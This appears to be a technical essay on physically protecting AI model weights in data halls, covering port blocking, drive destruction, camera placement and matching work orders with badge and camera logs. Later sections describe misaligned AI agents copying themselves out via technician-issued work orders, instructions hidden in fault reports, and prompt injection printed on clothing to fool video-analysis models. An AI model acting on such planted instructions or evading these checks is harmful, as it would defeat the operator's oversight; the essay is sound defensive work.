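A thief who relies on such a card has to leave it connected for much of a shift, or plant it on one visit and collect it on another. Guards can't count on finding the card in a search, so the operator should make it hard to connect. Staff can switch off unused ports in the server's firmware and block them with plugs that need a special tool to remove. When a repair requires a port, the remote team turns on only that port until the job is finished. A list of approved devices is a weaker defence, because a malicious device can identify itself as an approved keyboard.

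### Site-issued tools and sealed kits

Aircraft mechanics often keep each tool in a cut-out of its own shape, so they can see when one is missing and may still be inside an engine. Data hall staff can use the same method to check that every tool is back before they close a rack. Keeping the tools permanently on the floor also makes screening at the door more effective, because staff then have no reason to carry metal and guards can take each alarm seriously. When technicians carry their own screwdrivers, the metal detector sounds for all of them, and guards soon learn to wave them through.

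Vendors' engineers often want to use their own laptops, which hold the vendor's diagnostic software. The site can instead buy a laptop, remove its radios, check and install the software, and wipe the machine after each job. If the engineer needs to send diagnostic files back to the vendor, someone at the site has to review them first, because a copy of a crashed server's memory could contain model weights or keys.

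Spare parts need checking before they reach the floor. Staff other than the installer compare each part's serial number with the supplier's record, inspect the part and reinstall its firmware where they can. They then seal it in a kit with the cables and screws the job needs. If they choose parts from stock at random, someone at the supplier who has altered one part can't know which server will get it.

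A seal on the delivery box isn't enough. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reports from 2015 that the NSA intercepted network equipment bound for Syria, implanted malware and sent it on. They suggest occasionally taking some sensitive devices apart to look for hidden radios or storage. This ruins some hardware, so a site would take apart only a small sample.

When the vendor's engineer brings a part the site doesn't stock, the repair has to wait until the part is inspected. At the prices assumed earlier, a day's delay costs $480 per server, so the site can afford to refuse to install uninspected parts.

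### The wireless ban and the rules for classified rooms

The SL5 Standard (Thiergart et al.) requires all equipment in a Red Zone to be hardwired and permits no wireless devices. This rule is one of the standard's measures against TEMPEST attacks, in which a spy picks up signals that electronic equipment unintentionally emits. The walls must also block radio signals, and systems in Weight Enclaves that process protected models must have shielded racks.

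The draft's ban on wireless devices doesn't cover USB sticks, memory cards or old digital cameras, because they have no radio. The draft also draws on ICD 705, the US directive for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence, and the technical rules under that directive deal with recording devices. But the draft adopts only "an applicable subset" of these requirements, which depends on the threats the operator wants to stop. An operator should write its own rule covering anything that can record or store data, with or without a radio.

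People entering classified rooms normally leave phones, watches and other personal electronics outside, and the authority responsible for the room decides on exceptions. These rules depend heavily on people obeying them. Jack Teixeira, who did IT work at a US Air National Guard base, began by typing out classified text at work. According to the FBI, he then worried about being noticed, so he took documents home and photographed them there, which didn't require bringing a phone into the room. A judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison in 2024.

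At the fourth of their five security levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add exit screening and a ban on outside devices and Wi-Fi. They wrote these benchmarks for places where people work on research ideas, but both measures make sense for a data hall.

### Medical devices and safety radios

The sentence that bans wireless devices in Red Zones makes no exception for medical ones. Many hearing aids, insulin pumps and pacemakers contain radios, and people with pacemakers cannot remove them before entering. US disability law generally requires employers to make reasonable accommodations, so an operator that applied the ban literally would risk a lawsuit.

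A better approach is to decide case by case, as classified sites do. A security officer checks what the particular device can record and store, and whether the wearer can turn off its radio. Someone whose glucose sensor sends readings to a phone may be able to use a dedicated receiver, which has no camera or mobile connection. If the radio has to stay on, staff can record its normal signal and investigate any change. An occupational health adviser should keep the medical details and tell the guards only which device may enter. Otherwise people may hide a condition to avoid discussing it at the front desk.

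Safety radios are a harder problem because the shielding that stops a spy's transmitter also stops a guard's radio. Wired phones and emergency buttons along the aisles can replace radios for daily work. But fire crews bring their own radios, and local fire codes often require these to work inside large buildings. The operator may have to install antennas that carry emergency channels through the shielding. If the fire authority agrees, it could keep them off until an alarm sounds. An attacker with a hidden transmitter would then have a reason to set off the alarm, so staff should look for unknown signals whenever the antennas are on.

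### Finding hidden radios

Hidden transmitters are easier to detect in a shielded hall with no wireless equipment, because almost any radio signal there is worth investigating. In an ordinary office, sensors also pick up hundreds of phones, headsets and laptops. Comparing a signal's strength at several fixed sensors gives an estimate of where it comes from. Most alarms will probably come from people who forgot to take off a fitness band, but those are still worth knowing about.

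These sensors can't find a device that isn't transmitting. A phone in flight mode can still take photographs, and a recorder can save its recordings to a memory card. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside. The device had no power supply and worked only when someone outside aimed a radio signal at it. The Americans didn't find it until 1952.

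Specialists can search for electronics that are not transmitting with a detector that sends out a radio signal and picks up the response of electronic components. The detector is of little use beside a server, because it would respond to the server's own components, so the best time to search the bare walls is before the racks arrive.

### The OpenAI recording-device case

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room, according to the criminal complaint described in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Prosecutors accuse an OpenAI engineer of putting it there. The engineer has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting conversations and will stand trial on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case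 faces January trial*, 2026).

Prosecutors have not charged the engineer with espionage. They have pointed to contacts with Saudi officials, but the magistrate judge who granted $1 million bail in late November said, "There is no spy story that we’re talking about right now" (The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). OpenAI said it had seen no sign of improper access to weights, source code or customer data.

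The complaint, which has not been tested in court, also describes how OpenAI investigated. The conference room had no camera when the recorder was placed there. Cameras elsewhere in the offices showed the engineer near the room, which the engineer was not authorised to use, about six times in September. OpenAI then installed a camera inside, and the FBI says it filmed the engineer coming in and checking behind the television.

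*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports researchers' view that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. The recorder in the case was a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report that relays The Wall Street Journal. If the allegations are true, access to the meeting room was a weak point. A phone locker would have done little, because an employee authorised to be in the building could have carried the recorder in unnoticed.

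Office staff need their laptops and usually their phones, so a company can ban devices only in a few rooms. In those rooms, it could restrict who can open the door, put a camera on the entrance, block the ports on televisions, and have someone look behind the furniture before sensitive meetings. Turning off a port's data connection isn't enough if the port still supplies power.

Radio sensors might have helped, depending on whether the recorder transmitted sound. Prosecutors say the engineer used a chatbot to research a recorder that saves sound to a memory card, and how to add live listening. Live listening would normally need a transmitter, which a sensor can detect. A recorder that only saves to a card gives off no such signal, but someone has to come back for the card, and a camera can film that visit.

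The case is poor evidence about data halls. People hold conversations in meeting rooms, but a data hall is full of fan noise, and a terabyte of weights is too much to read aloud. The reports also don't describe the searches or vestibule that a well-guarded hall would have, so they can't show whether guards there would find a thumb-sized board in someone's clothing. A data hall operator can test this by asking a colleague to try to carry one in.

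### What leaks by screen or speech

Model weights are too large to leak through conversation, but the ideas used to make them are often short enough to say aloud. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems "algorithmic insights". Some fit into a few sentences or a few lines of code, and the workshop participants they consulted said that even transformative ones could leak through an overheard phone call. Stolen weights give a thief one working model, while a stolen training method can improve several generations of models if the thief has the computing power and engineers to use it.

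The report lists 44 ways to steal such insights, including reading someone else's screen (shoulder surfing). It cites a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, in which hired testers obtained sensitive information by looking around in 91% of attempts. About half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. The testers worked in offices, where there is much more to read than in a data hall. The experiment's sponsor, 3M, sells privacy filters for screens.

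Technicians on the floor seldom see research notes, but they may see status boards showing how many machines a training run uses, labels naming an unreleased model, or an engineer's fault description that contains too much detail about the work. Operators can blank the boards and use code names, since a technician needs to know which server has failed but rarely needs to know which model was running on it.

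Small secrets can also give access to model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider it impractical to extract a whole model through stray electronic signals, but say that stealing keys or passwords this way is more feasible. A 256-bit encryption key is 64 hexadecimal characters, so one photograph can capture it. Well-designed systems never display such a key, but a recovery code on a console or a password on a sticky note could be nearly as useful. Someone with a photograph of one of these and an encrypted drive from the scrap pile might be able to decrypt any weights stored on it.

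The 20 experts the researchers consulted disagreed about physical measures such as shielding and soundproofing. Some with backgrounds in conventional cybersecurity doubted that these were worth the cost, while most with intelligence backgrounds thought they were essential for defending against states. A phone locker for a data hall is cheap enough that the operator can install one without resolving that disagreement.

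### Checks on the way out

In the earlier example of a site with 30 paired repair visits a day, technicians leave the floor 60 times. If a guard needs two minutes to search each person and their belongings, the searches take two hours a day, which is short enough for the site to search everyone rather than a sample. Guards also need to be searched, by someone other than their usual partner, because guards committed many of the insider thefts in the RAND database.

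Some drives legitimately have to leave, such as the encrypted ones used for large transfers out of a Weight Enclave, and a guard can't tell these from other drives by looking. The guard needs a list of approved serial numbers and should stop any drive that isn't on it, however senior the person carrying it. The guard also checks the seal on each approved drive's case. The decryption key must travel separately, because a courier with both the drive and the key could read the weights.

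### Why a failed drive is so sensitive

A failed drive may still be readable, and it may be too damaged to run an erase command. Staff expect it to leave the rack and not be used again. A working drive that disappears sets off an alarm within seconds, but the loss of a failed one may go unnoticed until someone counts the scrapped drives.

Thieves take old equipment even when they have no interest in the data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a US Navy contractor who was sentenced to prison for stealing almost $600,000 worth of computer equipment. Such a thief could sell a drive holding model weights without knowing what was on it.

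Carelessness can have the same result. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Morgan Stanley's brokerage business $35 million, partly because it had hired a moving company with no experience of data destruction to dispose of thousands of drives and servers. The moving company sold equipment on, and some of it ended up on an online auction site with customers' data still readable.

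NIST's guideline on disposing of storage, SP 800-88, describes three methods. "Clear" means overwriting data with ordinary commands, which stops simple recovery tools. "Purge" means making recovery infeasible even for a well-equipped laboratory. "Destroy" also makes recovery infeasible and leaves the device unusable. Deleting the encryption key can count as purging if the drive encrypted everything from the start and no copy of the key survives.

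Many drives encrypt their contents with a key stored inside the drive, and a failed drive may not respond to a command to delete that key. If the key is stored on a separate server, staff can delete it there even if the drive no longer works. Each drive then needs its own key, because deleting a shared one would make the working drives unreadable too.

Even a drive that responds to an erase command may not erase its data. In 2011, researchers at the University of California, San Diego tested the built-in erase commands of several solid-state drives, and one drive reported success while all its data remained intact. Drives have improved since then, but an operator protecting weights from a foreign state has good reason to delete the encryption key and destroy the drive as well.

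### From fault report to shredder

Suppose a site has 12,500 servers with eight drives each, and 1% of the drives fail every year. That is 1,000 failed drives a year, or about three a day. A careful site would handle each one as follows.

1. Monitoring software reports errors, and remote staff confirm them. A technician's word isn't enough, because a thief could call a healthy drive broken to get it out of the rack.
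2. Remote staff delete the drive's key, with two people's approval. If the drive still responds, they order it to erase itself and record the result.
3. Two technicians remove the drive, and the witness checks its serial number, as with a failed server. At the rack, they seal it in a numbered bag that shows any attempt to open it, and record the bag's number beside the drive's.
4. They carry it straight to a locked room inside the protected area. The system records both times. If the walk normally takes four minutes, a walk of twenty needs an explanation.
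5. A custodian who had no part in the repair inspects the bag, reads the serial number through it and signs for the drive. The technicians drop it through a slot into a safe that takes two people to open.
6. Later that day, the custodian and a witness open the bag in front of a camera, scan the drive again and feed it into the shredder.
7. Somebody from another team compares the records with the inventory.

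Solid-state drives need a finer shredder than hard disks because they store data in chips, which a hard-disk shredder may leave whole. If a 30-terabyte drive has 16 chips, each holds nearly two terabytes. The drive spreads its data across the chips, so reading the data from one chip is very difficult, but the NSA still requires pieces of two millimetres or less for solid-state devices.

Many companies hire a contractor who brings a shredder on a truck. If the truck comes once a month, up to 83 failed drives collect in the safe, and together they could hold a whole model. Shredding each drive on the day of removal keeps the number at about three, and no drive has to leave the protected area intact.

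The largest cloud companies publish some of their procedures for storage drives. Google says it wipes retired drives in a process with two independent verifications and physically destroys on site any drive that fails it. Amazon's cloud business says it keeps storage devices under its control until it has decommissioned them using the methods in NIST's guideline. These descriptions are the companies' own and don't include how often drives go missing.

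The final comparison uses simple arithmetic:

drives at the start + deliveries − drives destroyed = installed + spare + awaiting destruction

If the site began the year with 102,000 drives, received 1,200 and destroyed 1,000, it should have 102,200. If staff count 100,000 installed, 2,196 spares and three in the safe, the total is 102,199 and one drive is missing. The team should match serial numbers as well as totals, because a thief can keep the total right by leaving a worthless drive in place of the stolen one.

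A thief could also move the label from the real drive to a dead one of the same model and let the custodian shred the dead one. Nobody can read the serial number electronically from a drive that doesn't respond, so by then nobody can detect the swap. The best protection is to seal the drive at the rack, with both technicians watching, before anyone can switch the labels.

### Parts the vendor wants back

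Under an ordinary warranty, the vendor sends a replacement and expects to get the failed part back. Its engineers study what went wrong, and the vendor may repair the part and send it to another customer. If the part is a drive that has held model weights, returning it could send a copy of the model to another company's repair centre.

Vendors sell contracts that, for an extra fee, let the operator keep a failed drive and still receive a new one. Dell calls this service "Keep Your Hard Drive", and Hewlett Packard Enterprise calls it "defective media retention". Without such a contract, the operator can usually keep the drive by paying for the replacement. Replacing 1,000 drives a year at an assumed $3,000 each would cost $3 million, so it is worth negotiating the right to keep failed drives before buying the servers.

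Failed accelerators are much more expensive to keep than failed drives. If 2% of a site's 100,000 accelerators need replacing each year, at an assumed $30,000 each, refusing to return them could cost $60 million a year. Their main memory normally loses its contents without power, so the risk is lower than with drives. But the boards also carry small permanent memory chips for firmware, and staff can't check what those chips hold by running a board that no longer starts. The operator could ask the vendor's engineers to examine failed boards on site, or agree with the vendor that staff may remove the chips before returning the boards.

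A warranty replacement may be a repaired part that has already been in another customer's machines and a repair centre. For hardware that handles model weights, the operator can ask for new parts only, or inspect repaired ones more closely.

The operator should check exactly which parts the contract lets it keep. Some contracts cover only drives, and some may not cover a drive that still works but that monitoring software has flagged as likely to fail. The operator should also check any lease, since it may require complete servers, including their drives, to be returned at the end of the term.

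## Matching work orders with badge records and camera footage

Repair records alone are not reliable evidence of what was done, because two colluding technicians can sign for steps they never carried out and a lone thief won't sign anything. Operators can therefore check these records against badge records, camera footage and machine logs. The aim is for every physical act on hardware that holds model weights to have an approved reason, named people and a picture. If any of these is missing, someone has to find out why.

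NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) includes a general form of this idea in control AU-6(6), which has an organisation compare its computer system logs with its physical access records. In NIST's example, an investigator checks that a person who logged in was in the building at the time. myctrl.tools' *AU-6(6) Correlation With Physical Monitoring*, a third-party copy of the control, lists it in the high baseline, which is for systems where a failure would do severe harm.

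*A Framework for Data-Driven Physical Security and Insider Threat Detection* (2018) applies rules of this kind to a worked scenario. The rules raise an alert when someone opens an employee's office but there is no record of that employee entering the building. They also flag a second employee whose credentials are used to connect a device to the network and who later leaves, again with no record of entering. In either case, someone may have borrowed a badge, or the employee may just have followed a colleague through the door. The scenario shows how the rules work, but not how many intruders they would catch in a real building.

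### Six records and three shared fields

| Record | What it shows | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Work order | Who should do what, to which rack and when | Whether they did it |
| Badge events | Who entered the hall and when | Where they went inside |
| Rack lock and door sensor | Which rack opened, when, and whose credentials opened it | Who stayed, and what they did |
| Camera footage | How many people were at the rack and what they handled | What a file or chip contained |
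| Server and network logs | When a machine lost power, a drive disappeared or a device appeared | Who caused it |
| Parts inventory | Which serial numbers went in and came out | Anything that staff didn't scan |

Under NIST's control AU-3, a log entry should show what happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome and who was involved. A door sensor can't supply all of that, so the site has to join the records by person, rack and time. Each person needs the same staff number in every system. The site also needs a list of the servers in each rack and a list of the cameras that can see each rack. If staff move a server without updating the server list, the next repair will look suspicious. Visitors' badges don't open doors, so the escort has to register each visitor by hand.

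Connecting the systems that hold these records can create a new security weakness. Thiergart and colleagues' design isolates the SL5 Network from all outside networks, but door and camera systems are often part of the building's own systems. A cable used to exchange logs between them and the protected network could also carry model weights out. The operator can instead send badge and camera records into the protected network over a one-way link, whose hardware can't carry data back, and compare them there.

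### The matching procedure

Software identifies the people at a rack from the credentials used at its lock and counts them on camera. It does this when the rack opens, every minute while it stays open, and once more after it closes.

```
FOR EACH rack opening:

  order = approved order that names this rack
          and covers the time it opened

  IF no such order exists:
      IF the people at the rack have an order for another rack:
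          flag WRONG RACK
      ELSE:
          flag NO ORDER

  ELSE:
      IF the order does not name everyone at the rack:
          flag WRONG PERSON
      IF the order requires two people
         AND fewer than two are at the rack at any moment:
          flag ONE PERSON
      IF the rack is still open 5 minutes after the order ends:
          flag OVERRUN

  IF a camera assigned to this rack has a gap
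     or a blocked view during the opening:
      flag MISSING FOOTAGE

  IF the server logs or inventory show a change
     that the order does not list:
      flag UNLISTED CHANGE
```

Staff need to agree in advance how to respond to each flag, because the person on duty overnight may be junior and alone.

| Flag | Common harmless cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| No order | An urgent repair that nobody wrote up | Withdraw the rack's decryption keys and send a guard |
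| Wrong rack | A misread label in a row of identical racks | Stop the work, then inspect the rack that the pair opened |
| Wrong person | A late swap because of illness | Stop until the dispatcher confirms the replacement |
| One person | A partner who has stepped out of view | Call the aisle's wired phone, and send a guard if the partner doesn't reappear |
| Overrun | A stuck bolt or a missing part | Look at the footage, then call the pair |
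| Missing footage | An open door or ladder in front of the camera | Check the other cameras, and inspect the machine if none shows the work |
| Unlisted change | An inventory that is out of date | Keep the server off until a fresh pair has checked it |

A work order does not count if someone approves it after the rack has been opened, because otherwise a thief with an accomplice in the office could have the paperwork written after the theft. Emergencies need their own type of order, which someone reviews the next day.

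The procedure starts from rack openings, so the site also has to check for records with no matching opening. If a drive disappears from the server logs while the rack's sensor reports a closed door, either the drive or the sensor has failed. Staff should also check for work orders that nobody carried out, since a technician may have signed for an inspection without going to the rack.

### An invented night shift

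Adams, Baker, Chen and Diaz are the four technicians on duty from 22:00 to 06:00. The dispatcher's software draws the pairs, and the site records six rack openings.

| Open | Rack | Credentials | Order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22:35–23:25 | C07 | Adams, Baker | Same rack and pair, 22:30–23:45 | Match |
| 22:50–23:50 | F12 | Chen, Diaz | Same rack and pair, 22:45–00:00 | Match |
| 00:20–02:03 | D03 | Adams, Chen | Same rack and pair, 00:15–01:30 | Overrun |
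| 00:40–01:30 | F04 | Baker, Diaz | Same rack and pair, 00:30–01:45 | Match |
| 03:30–04:25 | C17 | Baker, Chen | Same rack and pair, 03:15–04:30 | Match |
| 04:06–04:07 | C16, rear door | None | None | No order, missing footage, unlisted change |

At 01:35 the software flags rack D03. The security officer on duty checks the footage, which shows both Adams and Chen at the rack beside a seized bolt. They had stopped and called the engineer, who changed the steps of the work order but forgot to extend its end time. The officer records the cause and closes the flag. The next day the operator changes the form so nobody can revise a step without confirming the end time.

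Rack C16 is open for about a minute. The door sensor records this, but the lock has no record of a credential, so somebody has probably used a mechanical key. A server in C16 has just logged a new USB device. Baker and Chen are working on the next rack, C17. The front camera shows Chen reading a serial number aloud, but a panel leaning against C17's open door blocks the view at the back.

The officer has the remote team withdraw the keys for C16 and sends guards to bring both technicians off the floor. A new pair of technicians finds a small device in one of the server's ports. The officer treats the first two alike, because Chen may have agreed to stand at the front and read loudly while Baker, the obvious suspect, was behind the racks. The officer also preserves the footage and checks who last had access to the mechanical keys.

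The number of separate records that don't match is a better guide to how serious a flag is than how long the opening lasted. If the officer had ranked the flags by duration, the seized bolt would have looked more serious than the planted device. C16 had no work order, no credentials, no picture and an unexpected entry in a server log.

### Clocks that agree

Suppose the camera recorder runs four minutes slow. Footage labelled 04:06 would then show the aisle at 04:10, when C16 was shut and Baker was back at C17. The officer might conclude that the door sensor was faulty.

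NIST tells organisations to record times in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) or state the offset from it. It also has each site set its own tolerance for time differences between records. A tolerance of one second is easy for modern equipment to meet and precise enough to track people walking between racks. Records in local time without an offset are ambiguous on the autumn night when clocks go back, because 01:30 happens twice.

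An isolated network can't get the time from the internet, and a Red Zone's shielding also blocks satellite signals. The site needs its own reference clock inside, or an antenna outside that sends the time in over a one-way link. Anyone who can adjust that clock can make genuine records disagree, so changes to it should need two people's approval.

The connections between systems also break. Dunton (2025), in *Securing Data Centers*, a paper for the Security Industry Association, a trade body, warns that small mismatches between software versions routinely break integrations that used to work. A broken connection may produce no flags, which looks the same as a night with nothing to flag. A site can test for this by having two authorised people open an empty test rack without a work order every week and checking whether the flag appears.

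### Cameras that show faces and hands

Dunton says that reusing old specifications or copying them from other industries leads to failures such as cameras that are mounted 18 feet (5.5 metres) high but expected to recognise faces. The paper draws on operators, installers and manufacturers, and doesn't count how often this happens. A face is about 1.6 metres above the floor, so if a person stands three metres from the point below the camera, the camera looks down at an angle of about 52 degrees and mostly captures hair. At a more useful angle of 20 degrees, the person is more than 11 metres from the lens.

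Cameras capture less detail at greater distances. The industry measures detail in pixels per metre at the position of the person or object. The current international guideline, IEC's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2025), defines seven levels from 20 to 1,500 pixels per metre. *Pixel density based on IEC 62676-4:2025* (2025), a paper by the camera maker Axis, explains what a human viewer can see at each level. The last three columns below add calculations for a 4K camera, whose picture is 3,840 pixels wide.

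| Level | Pixels per metre | What a viewer can tell | Width the camera covers | Pixels across a 7 cm drive | Pixels across a 15 mm memory card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceive | 125 | That someone is moving, without distinguishing features | 30.7 m | 9 | 2 |
| Characterize | 250 | Type of person, gait and behaviour | 15.4 m | 18 | 4 |
| Validate | 500 | Whether it is a known person, and what they do | 7.7 m | 35 | 8 |
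| Scrutinize | 1,500 | Identity with high certainty | 2.6 m | 105 | 23 |

With a 90-degree lens, the ceiling camera in the example covers a strip almost 23 metres wide at the person's distance. That gives about 168 pixels per metre, too few even for "Characterize". A longer lens adds detail but takes in fewer racks.

The 2014 edition of the guideline used the word "identify" for 250 pixels per metre. Meissner (2025), who led the project that revised the standard, writes in *IEC 62676-4 newly released, including application guidelines* that this figure came from the days of analogue television, and that forensic experts consider it impossible to identify a person from video beyond reasonable doubt. An operator who copies a 2014 specification may therefore pay for cameras that "identify" people and get images that the new edition rates as good enough only to characterise them.

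The best place to record a face is the vestibule, where each person stands still in front of a camera at head height. The site can then aim its floor cameras at hands. At 500 pixels per metre, a viewer can see someone take a drive out of a server, but a memory card is only eight pixels long and too blurred to recognise. To show a card, a camera has to be close enough that its view covers only about four racks, or 2.4 metres at the typical rack width of 60 centimetres. The site can install these close cameras at the weight racks alone, or give each pair of workers a wired camera on a stand to set up at the open rack.

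Camera position matters as much as image detail. A technician's back hides the work from a camera behind them, and an open rack door can block a camera at one end of the aisle. Each weight rack therefore needs views from both ends of its front and rear aisles. The site should test these views by having someone of average build open every door and pretend to remove a drive. The pixel counts are valid only in good light and with a clean lens, and Axis itself warns that compression and lighting can spoil a picture that meets the guideline.

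If floor footage is sharp enough to make a label legible, it can also reveal a recovery code on a console. The footage therefore needs nearly as much protection as the machines it shows.

### How long to keep footage

NIST lets each organisation decide how long to keep video. The site should keep footage for longer than it might take to discover a loss. If staff count the drives once a year and delete footage after 90 days, the recordings of most thefts will be gone before anybody knows a drive is missing.

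Keeping everything is expensive. At an assumed one megabyte per second, a camera produces 86.4 gigabytes a day. For 200 cameras and 90 days:

200 × 86.4 × 90 = 1,555,200 gigabytes, or about 1.6 petabytes

The footage of repairs is much smaller. With 30 visits a day, an hour each, and four cameras per rack:

30 × 4 × 3.6 = 432 gigabytes a day, or about 158 terabytes a year

A sensible policy is to keep all footage for 90 days, keep clips of rack openings for several years, and count the drives every month. The drive count costs the least of the three. Footage linked to an open flag has to be kept until the investigation ends, even if the normal period has passed.

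### Who may open and approve an order

Matching can detect people who depart from their work orders, but not an order that is itself bad. Suppose someone writes an order to run a cable from a Weight Enclave to an ordinary network switch. If two honest technicians go to the right rack on time, work under four cameras and do exactly what the order says, every record will match even though the cable gives the weights a path out of the enclave.

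The person who approves a work order has to check whether the job makes sense. A fault report should come with evidence from a system the requester doesn't control, and a cabling change needs an engineer who knows what the cable connects. The approver should also see how many jobs the requester has recently opened on that rack.

Software already opens many repair orders because it detects failing parts before people do. This is reasonable as long as the software can't also approve the orders. A second source still needs to confirm the faults it reports, because an administrator who can alter the monitoring software can make it report a fault that doesn't exist.

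AI agents make this problem harder. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned or compromised AI models, which may sabotage research or try to copy themselves out, as a distinct kind of insider threat. The March 2026 draft contains no measures specific to that threat, though its measures against states largely apply to it too. An agent with permission to issue work orders could have a technician plug in a cable for it. An outsider might also hide instructions for the agent in a vendor's fault report.

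An agent can usefully draft work orders, sort them by urgency and look for contradictions, but a person should approve any order for racks that hold model weights. A second copy of the same model is a poor substitute for that person, because an input that fools one copy will probably fool the other. The records should show which agent acted, its version and whom it acted for, so agents shouldn't share an account.

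One person can approve all the work orders at a single site, but a large operator needs a team. At three minutes per order, 30 orders a day take an hour and a half. An operator with 50 such sites has 1,500 orders a day, which take 75 hours and require more than 12 people working six productive hours each. Those people will be tempted to approve orders without checking them. Pre-approved templates for simple jobs, such as replacing a fan, would leave more time for orders that involve cables, firmware or drives.

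### Separate control of orders and footage

Anyone who controls both the orders and the footage can do an unauthorised job, write an order to fit it and delete the clip that contradicts it. At Sumitomo, the security supervisor had allegedly tampered with the cameras. The operator should therefore divide the work roughly like this:

| Role | May | May not |
|---|---|---|
| Requester, including software and AI agents | Open an order | Approve it |
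| Approver | Accept or reject an order | Assign or carry out the work |
| Dispatcher | Run the draw for the pair | Change the order |
| Technicians | Do the work and sign for it | Edit the record after signing |
| Camera administrator | Maintain cameras and storage | Open orders, or delete footage alone |
| Reviewer | Read all the records | Change any of them |

NIST's catalogue includes optional rules that let only a small group manage the logs, give everyone else who needs them read-only access, and require two people to approve moving or deleting records. Sites can also store the logs on a separate machine, or on media that nobody can rewrite. NIST's reason for restricting who manages the logs is that administrators might switch off or alter records of their own actions.

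A small site may not have enough people for six roles on a night shift. It can combine requester and dispatcher with little harm, or have staff at another site do the approving and reviewing. The camera administrator should never be the approver. If a senior manager can override every system, each override should alert someone outside that manager's department.

### Why almost every flag is false

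Misuse is so rare that even an accurate check produces mostly false flags. Take the operator with 1,500 rack openings a day, or 547,500 a year. Suppose one of these is a real misuse, the check has a 90% chance of catching it, and it wrongly flags 1% of honest openings:

real flags: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 a year

false flags: 547,499 × 0.01 ≈ 5,475 a year

share that are real: 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 5,475) ≈ 1 in 6,000

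The operator gets 15 flags a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes only two and a half hours. The harder problem is that someone who reviewed every flag would work for more than a year, on average, before finding a real incident. By then the reviewer will have learned to assume that each flag has a harmless cause, such as a stuck bolt.

A second signal can change this, provided that it goes wrong for different reasons. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first.

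| When the site raises a flag | False flags a year | Chance of catching the misuse | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the first signal alone | 5,475 | 90% | 1 in 6,000 |
| Only on both signals, if they are independent | 55 | 81% | 1 in 69 |
| Only on both, if half of the first signal's false flags also trigger the second | 2,738 | 81% | 1 in 3,400 |
| On either signal, if they are independent | 10,895 | 99% | 1 in 11,000 |

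If the site investigates only events that both independent signals flag, it has about one a week and can examine each thoroughly, but it is less likely to catch misuse. It can avoid this drawback by sending a guard at once when both signals flag an event and reviewing single flags within a day, though a thief could leave with a drive in that time.

One mistake can easily raise two flags, which are then not independent. If an engineer types the wrong rack number into an order, for example, the pair appears to be at the wrong rack and the inventory shows an unlisted change. The rear-door sensor and the server's USB log are a better combination, because a typing error affects neither. Temperature, leak and power sensors can supply further signals. The calculation also assumes that a thief who evades one signal is no more likely to evade the other, which is doubtful if the thief knows the building.

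The operator can also remove the causes of false flags. Scanning a rack's label instead of typing its number prevents mistyped rack numbers, and basing end times on how long past repairs took prevents unrealistic ones. If such fixes cut the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1%, about one flag in 600 is real, and the chance of catching the misuse does not fall.

### What automated video analysis can do

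People are poor at watching screens for long periods. *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance* (Donald, Donald and Thatcher, 2015) reports a test in which 42 professional operators and 31 novices watched a 90-minute video for four kinds of behaviour. Participants detected half of the target behaviours and raised many false alarms. Novices and general surveillance operators got worse over time, while specialists held steady for an hour and then improved. A guard watching a wall of screens therefore shouldn't be the main protection for weight racks, and it is better to show a trained reviewer the few minutes of footage around a flag.

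Vendors say that software can do much of the monitoring. Dunton reports that users say AI analysis has cut nuisance alarms (alarms with harmless causes) by as much as 90%. This is a best-case figure collected by a trade body, and the paper describes no test behind it. The paper also omits how many real events the software missed, which matters because software can cut nuisance alarms simply by raising fewer alarms of every kind.

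If the 90% held for rack openings and the software dismissed no real misuse, the 5,475 false flags would fall to about 550. If the software also dismissed half of the real cases, the chance of catching the one misuse would fall from 90% to 45%, and the operator might not notice for years. So before letting software close flags, an operator should stage a few dozen thefts on machines that hold no model weights and count how many the software dismisses. Nobody appears to have published such a test for work at server racks.

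Software can fairly easily count the people at an open rack, or detect that a camera has gone dark or that a panel blocks the view. Both checks would have helped at C16. Telling a permitted cable from a forbidden one is much harder, and no software can do it if the picture contains too few pixels. Axis notes that the levels in the new guideline are for human viewers and that software needs its own figures. According to Meissner, 500 pixels per metre is enough for most face-recognition programs, and 20 is enough for many programs that only detect movement at a distance.

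Newer AI models can describe what happens in a video in ordinary language, which may help with the harder tasks. But an attacker can target the model itself, for example by wearing a shirt printed with instructions to it. Thiergart and colleagues want every image and video that an AI model might take in from outside to be screened for such content, but they consider reliable detection an unsolved research problem. The model should therefore be able to raise flags but not cancel those raised by a door sensor or server log.

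### Privacy objections and the law

Matched records show what a technician does all day, including each trip to the toilet, each slow repair and which colleagues talk in the aisle. A manager could use them to rank people by speed or to see who is organising a union. Docking pay for overruns would also damage security, because technicians would rush or ask for longer time windows than they need.

Even a low error rate will repeatedly flag honest people. A technician who does six repairs a shift for 220 shifts a year opens racks 1,320 times, so a 1% false rate would produce about 13 flags a year. Nobody should hold a flag against a technician until someone has reviewed it and heard the technician's explanation. The operator can also keep the records away from line managers and log every search, so that misuse, such as a reviewer looking up an ex-partner, leaves a trace. NIST's catalogue includes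 an option for logging searches of personal data. It also says that organisations generally add information about workplace conduct to this kind of analysis only when they suspect someone of involvement in an incident, and that they take legal advice first.

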